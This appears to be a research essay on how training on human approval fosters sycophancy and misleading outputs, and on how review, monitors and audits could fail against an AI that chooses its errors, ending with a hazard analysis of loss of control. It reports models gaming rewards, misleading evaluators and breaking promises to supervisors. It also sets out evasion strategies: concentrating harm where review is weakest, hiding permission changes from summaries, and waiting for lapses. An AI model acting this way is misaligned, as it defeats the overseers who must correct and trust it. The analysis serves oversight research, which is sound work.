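Suppose a developer asks a model whether a payment function handles refunds. The model can answer wrongly that the function subtracts refunds and explain how, or it can answer correctly that the function seems to ignore them, while adding that it is not certain. Suppose also that reviewers who compare the two answers without running the code choose the wrong one 70% of the time.

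A standard reward model converts that preference into a difference in score equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. In the idealised form of training that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, the result is

odds of the wrong answer after training = odds before × (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^β

where β measures how strongly the training pursues reward. If the model began by giving the wrong answer 20% of the time, it gives it 37% of the time when β is 1 and 76% when β is 3. Had the reviewers preferred the right answer 70% of the time, training with β at 3 would have cut the wrong answer to about 2%.

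Nobody in this example intends to deceive anyone. The reviewers pick the answer that looks better, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. It is reasonable for reviewers who cannot check an answer to consider how confident it sounds, since confidence is often a fair clue that an answer is right. But training on that clue rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, which makes the clue less reliable.

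Real reviewers seem to favour one-sided answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were correct. When the explanation argued only in the answer's favour, a much larger share of the answers they accepted were wrong than with the other kinds of explanation. That share was lowest when the explanation gave both the answer's strengths and its weaknesses.

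Even when a slight majority of reviewers prefers misleading answers, training may not reward those answers, because the reward also reflects how strong each preference is. Suppose that 60% of reviewers prefer the misleading answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but the misleading answer in the tenth contains a blatant error and 99% reject it. The average log-odds of preferring the misleading answer are then slightly negative, so the honest answers score higher overall. Reviewers who reliably reject blatant errors therefore also help somewhat with errors they miss, but this gives no protection against a model whose errors are all subtle.

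### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

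Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from ever larger batches made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. In this test, training on approval therefore favours correcting the user more often than agreeing with the mistake, but a model that had gone through full RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

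Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. If this is true, it applies directly to coding agents, whose users normally write the request and then approve the result.

Agreement can also please people while weakening their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgements that were not their own, or have them act against their values. For instance, users asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted Claude's verdict, or sent a message Claude had written without changing a word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential for false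 beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The problem was concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where there were signs that harm had actually happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who had acted against their values, or adopted judgements that were not theirs, gave far fewer favourable ratings and often expressed regret. But users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation more favourably than average, presumably because they did not know the belief was false. Similarly, a developer who unknowingly approves work with a hidden fault is recorded as satisfied with it.

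These ratings cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give feedback. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The ratings show that approval and good judgement do not always go together, but they do not show that training on approval caused the conversations.

### The feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewer fatigue could make this problem worse over time. A tired reviewer approves an agent's plans quickly, and the agent's developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them. The agent then produces what tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Because this work is easier to approve, people scrutinise it less, and the next round of approvals carries even less information. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a "potential" loop,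 and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

Researchers have measured the decline in scrutiny. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, for example, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on.

Some companies do train on what users accept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company also trains its autocomplete tool on which suggestions users accept or reject. The tool handles more than 400 million requests a day. Neither account separates tired users' responses from alert users' responses, and responding to an edit is different from approving a permission request.

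A deployed model can also learn to exploit the way its developer calculates reward. Cursor's coding model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Exploiting a scoring gap in this way is easier to detect than a change in how persuasive the model's summaries are. Evidence that training leads models to exploit reviewers' own weaknesses comes from research on sycophancy and a disputed 2024 experiment.

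The final step is conjecture that people check less when work is easier to approve, which worsens the next round of training. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that follows an agent and its reviewers through a full cycle.

The loop also requires tired reviewers to favor work that looks smooth. If they approved 97% of all work regardless of how it looked, good and bad work would earn the same reward, and their approvals would give training no signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent can present a plan candidly, with its problems, or smoothly, without them.

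| Share of plans approved | Candid plan | Smooth plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers | 90% | 40% |
| Tired reviewers | 80% | 95% |

Candid plans earn more approval overall until about 77% of reviews come from tired reviewers, after which smooth plans earn more. On these figures, moderate fatigue weakens the incentive to be candid but doesn't reverse it, so a company could see no sign of trouble for a long time before the incentive reversed.

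Jackson and colleagues argue that real users want their work done and are less forgiving than a simulated test, so attempts to game the reward tend to show up as complaints that the company can act on. In their comparison, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The argument holds for faults that users notice, but a hidden defect also remains in the code, as does an unnoticed line in a settings file. Jackson and colleagues write that the model usually receives feedback within an hour, long before many such faults would surface.

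### The 2024 experiment and its critics

The best-known evidence that RLHF can teach models to mislead reviewers comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, experienced readers hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run the code and write tests.

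The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on earlier human judgements of the same kind of task, and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of the programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

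| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved the models' answers more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every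 test an evaluator wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This means the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious problems with the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The experiment's code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had little means of telling whether it was. A model trained under these conditions cannot earn reward by finding the right answer, so training favors arguing well for a guess.

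The critics then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that could read the full passage and giving the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but restored the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the model no longer became less accurate as its reward rose. Of the three arrangements, they reran only the one with general preferences, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code.

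In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the design as realistic. They write that many companies shorten inputs to save computing power, and that a person with limited time cannot check a long document either. The second point is partly persuasive, since a developer who approves a summary without opening the files rewards an argument without seeing the evidence. But it does not explain why the model should also lack the passage. The original study presented its training as standard practice, and that claim no longer holds for the question-answering task. The results on that task are evidence only about an extreme case, in which neither the reviewer nor the model can determine the correct answer.

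Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates a reason to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their own users. They object that the experiment shows little about whether, or how strongly, the incentive takes effect when a company trains on annotators' ratings, which they consider importantly different from users' feedback. This doubt does not extend to approvals from an agent's users, because those are users' feedback.

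### Rewarding results that a computer can check

One response is to replace human ratings with automated checks. If a model is rewarded when its program passes tests or its proof satisfies a proof checker, writing a persuasive summary doesn't increase the reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours wrong answers, the developer has specified the check badly and can fix it, whereas a reward model that learns a bias from human raters is reproducing their preferences, as it was trained to do.

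Automatic checks reward only what they measure. The programs in the 2024 experiment earned full reward by passing two easy tests, but many were wrong. The repaired payment test passes whether or not the agent has added a line to the settings file, and regardless of what the agent writes in its summary. Checking the code also does not necessarily teach a model to report honestly on it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that models' tendency to disclose failure is unstable under reinforcement learning.

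A model may also learn to aim for a high score from whatever checks its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether four versions of OpenAI's o3 model followed their users and developers or their grader, the automatic process that scored their work. The versions were saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Following either one usually leads to the same behavior, so the researchers invented cases where the two conflicted. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of made-up documents stating, for example, that the grader rewarded one harmless coding style while users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If the copies' coding styles matched what the grader supposedly rewarded, the researchers called the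 model reward-seeking.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, though the rise was clear on some and doubtful on others. Changes were much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

Another experiment created a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its work.

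| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Told that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted results changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its word almost every time. This can be read as hopeful, since a grader that rewards honesty seems to produce it. But that honesty depends on what the model believes the grader wants, and Højmark and colleagues argue that it is likely to fail when the model expects to be checked poorly or not at all.

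The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the released o3 had further training that these versions lacked. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. However, results from other models point in the same direction. Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The ordinary version shifted towards the grader's taste by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86. Similar training raised the shift in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, only from 2 points to 15.

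### Rewarding written principles

Developers can also write down principles for how a model should behave and have another AI system score answers against them. A rule against endorsing false claims does not depend on whether a rater enjoys agreement, and Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for this approach. They also propose a narrower remedy, which is to reduce the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. However, applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A model can agree by choosing which facts to mention, and training against an imperfect detector may teach it to agree in this way.

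Training on principles still requires a judge to apply them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change how often Claude did this. That is better than the users' own ratings would suggest, but the reward model did not reliably discourage the behaviour. AI judges may also favour a particular outcome, like those that mislabelled transcripts in the experiments by Lynch and colleagues.

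Written principles do not remove the problem of reward-seeking either, because a model can learn what the judge checks for without adopting the principle. Højmark and colleagues expect this to make safety training less effective as models improve, and cite preliminary evidence that such training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders. Mitchell and colleagues would keep human approval as part of training if developers audit it against separate measures of review quality. They see the shift to AI feedback as another reason to doubt that human feedback will correct a system's faults.

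A written principle can forbid behavior that no test of the payment code would catch, such as an agent widening its own permissions. The judge can enforce that principle only if it sees the settings file. If it scores only the agent's summary, an agent that adds a line giving itself more permissions and leaves it out of the summary earns the same reward as one that never added the line.

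## Why chosen errors are harder to catch than accidental ones

An agent that widens its own permissions and leaves this out of its summary has put the error where the developer is least likely to find it. Accidental errors occur in closely checked and barely checked work alike, so a reviewer can catch most of them and still miss nearly every error deliberately placed where there is little checking.

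### Average and worst case

A model with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the developer catches 10% of harmful settings changes, 50% of harmful commands and 90% of harmful code edits. Suppose also that when the agent fails by accident, 20% of its harmful actions are settings changes, 30% are commands and 50% are code edits. The developer's catch rate for accidents is then

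0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 62%

If a system had access to these rates and chose its harmful actions to avoid detection, it would make them all settings changes, and the developer would catch only 10% of them.

The developer could divide attention differently. If lowering the catch rate on one kind of action by a percentage point raises it by a point on another, the developer has 150 points to distribute.

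| How the developer divides attention | Settings | Commands | Code | Accidents caught | Chosen errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest accidents first | 0% | 50% | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| As in the example | 10% | 50% | 90% | 62% | 10% |
| In proportion to accidents | 30% | 45% | 75% | 57% | 30% |
| Evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern in defending several sites with a limited budget. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they have most effect, while the best policy against an opponent who chooses the target spreads them to protect the most vulnerable site. Neither matches the common practice of allocating resources proportionally.

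Compared with the original example, the even split catches 40 percentage points more of the chosen errors but 12 points fewer of the accidental ones. If all errors do equal harm, the even split prevents more harm overall only when more than about 23% of harmful actions are chosen, which seems high for an ordinary coding agent. If a chosen error does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold falls to about 3%.

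The 10% figure also depends on the system knowing where the review is weakest. If the system picked among the three kinds of action at random, the developer would catch 50% on average. If it picked settings changes 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, the developer would catch 34%. Partial knowledge is therefore enough to lower the catch rate well below that for accidental errors, and a system could get it from the developer's past responses.

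Errors can also concentrate where reviewers are weakest without the system knowing or intending it. Suppose training removes the errors that reviewers catch and reproduces the rest in the same proportions. Reviewers catch 62% of the errors in the initial, accidental mix. After one round of training, nearly half of the remaining errors are settings changes, and reviewers catch 36%. After another round, they catch 24%. Real training is much less tidy, but training on approval pushes in this direction, so the worst case matters even to someone who doubts that AI systems scheme.

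### Repeated attempts

A low catch rate is less useful to a system that has to act several times. If each attempt has an independent chance *c* of being caught,

P(at least one catch in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

Over seven attempts, the developer has about a 52% chance of at least one catch if the catch rate *c* is 10%, and a 99% chance if it is 50%. On average, nine harmful actions get through before the first catch at the lower rate, but only one at the higher rate. Raising the weakest catch rate therefore helps most against harm that takes many steps, and much less when a single action, such as sending customer records to an outside server, does all the damage.

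Catching the agent once is enough only if the developer then does more than reject the action. If the agent is allowed to carry on, repeated attempts work in its favour. With a 50% catch rate, there is a 99% chance that at least one of seven attempts gets through. With a 90% catch rate, the chance is still 52%.

The attempts may not be independent either. A developer who misses a harmful settings change because they are tired may notice the next one, but a developer who doesn't understand the file will probably miss them all. If one developer in ten understands it and always spots the harm, while the other nine never do, the chance of catching at least one harmful change is 10% whether there is one attempt or seven.

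### Waiting for an opportunity

Catch rates vary with time as well as with the kind of action. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, missed dangerous commands more often late in a session, so an agent could improve its chances of avoiding detection by waiting.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe how an attacker's patience undermines ordinary risk estimates. A common formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. But some attackers wait until their chance of success is high enough. The more patient they are, the less often they attack and the more likely each attack is to succeed, so a defender who doesn't know how patient they are cannot estimate either probability.

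An estimate can also become wrong because an attacker learns it. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker picks the third, so neither of the two attacks ranked most likely happens.

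Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox give an example in which attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded with no defence in place. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work and switch to A if it won't. A defender who expects B and spends everything on stopping it then saves 540,000 lives on average, while one who splits the defence saves 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad across all the probabilities the attacker might be using. The even split in the table above follows the same rule.

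A good record is weak evidence about a system that chooses when to fail. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent is sound, a 19% chance that it is careless and spoils one change in 100, and a 1% chance that it will do harm only when a particular opportunity arises. The agent then makes 500 changes that are all known to be faultless, but none of them offers that opportunity. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is careless falls from 19% to under 0.2%, while the chance that it is waiting rises slightly, to 1.2%. A sound agent and a waiting one would both have produced this record, so the record is no evidence of which one the company has. Changes that did offer the opportunity would be informative, provided the agent could not tell that someone was testing it.

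### Adding another check

An obvious response to a weak review is to add an automated monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a person misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 2%. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(person misses, given that the monitor missed)

A person may miss a much larger share of the harmful actions that get past a monitor than of harmful actions in general. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the person ordinarily misses 20%. If the person relaxes when the monitor raises no alarm, and so misses 60% of the actions the monitor missed, 6% of all harmful actions get past both. If whatever gets an action past the monitor also gets it past the person, the full 10% get through and the person catches none of them. Someone who had measured each check separately would still expect only 2% to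 get through.

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) analysed how readers of breast X-rays perform with software that marks suspicious areas. They warn against assuming that the reader and the software miss cancers independently, because some cancers may be hard for both to detect. The two miss rates may therefore have a positive covariance across cases, which would make the share of cancers missed by both larger than independence predicts.

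Their illustrative figures also show where improving the software helps most. Readers using it miss about 14% of easy cancers and 60% of difficult ones, or 18.9% overall if nine cancers in ten are easy. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers cuts the overall figure only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers cuts it to 17.1%. An adversary that could choose the cases, as a disease cannot, would present only difficult ones. Improving the software on difficult cases would then cut the miss rate from 60% to 42%, and improving it on easy ones would have no effect.

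Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested mammogram readers on 60 cases that included 30 cancers. The software had failed on 20 of those cancers, an unusually high share. Twenty readers saw the software's marks, and another 19 judged the same X-rays without them.

| What the software did with the cancer | Missed by readers without the marks | Missed by readers with the marks |
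|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only other areas | 34% | 47% |
| Marked nothing | 54% | 79% |

The readers who worked without the software's marks also missed far more of the cancers that it had left unmarked, and a lack of marks could not have made them less careful. Evidently, many of the cancers that the software missed were also hard for people to detect. Seeing an unmarked image seems to have made readers perform even worse. They may have searched less carefully, or found something ambiguous and assumed it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

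The size of that further effect is uncertain. Alberdi and colleagues did not randomly assign readers to the groups, and the readers who had the software also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly, although that difference could have been chance. Six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Excluding those, readers missed 46% of unmarked cancers when working alone and 67% with the software.

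The readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. If a reviewer's monitor suddenly faced errors chosen to get past it, the reviewer might be equally slow to notice that it was missing more of them.

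Replacing the person with another AI model does not make the checks independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. At that correlation, if one check misses 10% of false claims and another misses 20%, both miss about 5%. Using probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer, reduced the share of false claims that both checks accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28.

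*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Both studies measured the overlap in mistakes on ordinary questions. A system that chose its errors would do best to make them where the checks share a weakness, which would move the result from 5% towards the 10% limit.

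### Inspection games

Game theorists study a similar conflict in inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule they have a reason to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and describes its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

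These games often have no stable outcome in which both sides act predictably. If the inspector always checks, the other side obeys and the checks seem a waste of money. If the inspector then stops, the other side breaks the rule, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works this out for ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare if

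probability of inspection × fine = fare

With an invented fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would need to check 5% of passengers. Munich's actual figures roughly satisfied the equation. In theory, the fines should also have paid for the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus writes that this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. The average inspection rate was therefore about right, but the rate for habitual fare dodgers was too low.

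Unpredictable audits help because an agent can't tell when it is safe to misbehave. Suppose a company can audit three of an agent's next ten sessions, and that an audit always finds a violation. If the agent can identify those three sessions in advance, it can misbehave in any of the others and the company will never catch it. But if the company picks the three at random, a violation in the first session has a 30% chance of being caught.

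A fixed number of audits still has a weakness, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses for inspections spread over time. Someone who can count the inspections knows when none are left. In the example, an agent that behaves until it has seen three audits has a 70% chance of reaching at least one session in which it can safely misbehave. The company can remove that safe period by deciding separately before each session, with a 30% chance of an audit every time, but it will then sometimes need more than three audits.

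The company can disclose the 30% figure. Von Stengel shows that an inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule, using something like a roulette wheel that the other side can verify. The other side then obeys for as long as inspections remain. Only the result of each draw has to stay secret. Without this commitment, an inspector who sees only good behaviour is tempted to stop checking.

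*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work. In this model, without a commitment, a heavier penalty for the system makes the auditor check less often, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's own costs and benefits. The auditor checks only if violations are common enough to justify the effort, which is more than one faulty change in 400 under the checking-cost figures used earlier. Such an auditor would have no reason to check a system that kept its harmful changes just below that rate.

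Officials have complained that analysts who build these models assume that states will break treaties they have signed. Avenhaus replies that analysts must work out what a state would gain by cheating before they can show that complying is its best choice. Likewise, calculating how often a reviewer would catch an AI system that chose its errors does not imply that any particular system would choose them.

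### When detection deters

Deterrence requires detection to cost the system something. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state complies if

catch rate > gain from success ÷ (gain from success + loss if caught)

To deter a violation, the loss from being caught must exceed the gain from going undetected if the catch rate is 50%, and must exceed nine times that gain if the catch rate is 10%. If the loss is zero, no catch rate below 100% deters, because the state loses nothing by trying. False alarms weaken deterrence further, since they can penalise a state that has complied.

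It is unclear what counts as a loss for an AI agent. Being shut down or retrained is a loss only if it interferes with something the agent is pursuing, and a rejected command may only delay it briefly. An agent that is indifferent to what happens after the current task has little to lose by being caught at the end of it. The company can still stop the agent and re-examine its earlier work, but it has to rely on catching harmful actions because it cannot count on discouraging them.

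Von Stengel's main model also assumes that an inspection always finds a violation that happens at the same time. Human reviewers are less reliable. A company that audits 30% of sessions but recognises only 20% of the harm in them catches 6% of the harm overall. Researchers have studied some games with imperfect inspections, but *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives audit policies with guaranteed performance, leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

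### Limits on moving attention

The even split depended on the developer being able to move attention freely, but more attention only raises the chance of examining an action. If the developer recognises the harm in just 20% of bad settings changes, the catch rate cannot exceed 20% even if the developer opens every one. To let fewer bad changes through, the developer needs to understand the settings better, or the company needs to stop the agent from changing them.

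An even split is also wrong if some errors matter more than others. Avenhaus, drawing on work on arms control, reports that inspectors should put more effort where violators gain more, and that violations concentrate there too. Suppose that a successful settings change is worth four times as much to the system, and does four times as much harm, as a bad command or code edit. The best division of the 150 points then gives about 83 to settings changes and 33 to each of the others. The expected harm is the same whichever the system chooses, and is a third of the expected harm from a settings change under an even split.

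Any such calculation needs a catch rate for each kind of action, which people usually measure by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cautions that a planted flaw may not resemble the errors that models really make. This matters more for the worst case than for the average. If a kind of harmful action is rare and nobody thought to plant it, it may hardly change the average catch rate. But if reviewers almost never catch it, its catch rate is the true minimum, and a system that found it would have no reason to choose any other kind.

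## What hazard analysis finds when people and AI are studied as one system

A company can measure catch rates only for the kinds of harmful action it has thought of. To find the others, engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could enter a state that leads to harm. Many traditional methods look for parts that could break, which suits pumps and valves better than human oversight. Oversight can fail even when the agent, the approval prompt and the developer each work roughly as the company expected.

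### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off when sensors on the legs signalled contact with the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) notes that the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h even though every component had performed as designed.

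A test of the software against its requirements would have found nothing wrong, and neither would a test of the sensors, although one could call the missing requirement a software fault.

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, works out how each could fail and combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this is reliable only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. Human oversight meets none of these conditions. For instance, a developer reads an agent's changes less carefully after a long run of good ones, so testing the developer alone is of little use for predicting how the two will perform together.

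Looking only at parts can also lead to the wrong remedy. At an Austrian university, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots. But the pedals broke because the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Similarly, a company that finds a bad line in its settings file might retrain the developer who approved it, when the problem is what the approval prompt shows.

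### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method the handbook teaches, treats safety as keeping a system within limits. "Control" here means anything that helps do this, from a software check to a manager's order or a law. The term is much broader here than in the research field of AI control.

Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable. They then list hazards, the states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard because the operators can prevent it. The wind direction may determine whether anyone dies, but it is part of the environment and so is not a hazard. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the plant must not release radioactive material".

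The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and machines in the system. In the payment example, the developer controls the agent through instructions and approvals, and gets feedback from the agent's summary and list of edits. Every controller acts on a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. A developer who wrongly thinks the agent has edited only test code has a faulty process model.

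Analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. A command can cause harm if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they should not, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. Approving the line in the settings file is an example of the second case.

In the last step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could occur. The controller may have misjudged accurate information or received bad information. Scenarios also cover correct commands that never took effect, such as when a developer withdraws a permission but the agent keeps using a password issued earlier.

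### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent used internally by a composite AI company. They based the company on AI developers' public documents, legislation and research on AI control. They assumed it already had substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, restrictions on what some agents can do, and human review of the agent's code before it is merged into the company's codebase. They asked whether people could still lose the ability to limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

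The analysts did not try to estimate the probability of loss of control, because nobody has an established way to break it into steps that can be given numbers, no catastrophic case exists to provide a base rate, and tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are still immature.

The analysis lists six losses and eight hazards. One loss is that people lose control over the company's infrastructure or code. One hazard that could lead to this loss is that the company's safeguards no longer match the model's capabilities or autonomy. For example, a company might design its stop procedure for an agent that pauses every few minutes, then keep that procedure for a newer agent that works alone all day. The corresponding constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work they can cover.

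In the control structure, a safety and security team and a software engineer oversee the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. Both the team and the engineer can stop it. For the safety team, Carlucci and colleagues found three ways in which the stop command could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | The safety team's stop command |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is producing harmful output and the team does not stop it |
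| Given wrongly | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
| Given at the wrong time | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Given for the wrong duration | None listed |

They trace the late stop to two main causes. In one, the team correctly sees that it must act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning exists but is delayed or lost before it reaches the team. They add that the warning may be buried among routine alerts, or that automated systems may already have passed the harmful code on.

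The delays add up, and a stop prevents the harm only if

delay in feedback + delay in deciding + delay in carrying out the stop < time until the harm is irreversible

Public accounts of monitoring used in the study suggest that a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team then needs 20 minutes to authorise a stop and one minute to carry it out. The total of 51 minutes is fast enough if a harmful change takes an hour to reach customers, but too slow if it takes 15 minutes. Removing the authorisation step would only cut the total to 31 minutes, so in the second case only faster feedback can help. If the agent works alone for a day, the harm may be complete before the interaction ends and the 30 minutes begin.

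In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, nearly all the delay came from the feedback, which took about three days. Stopping the runs took no more than an hour.

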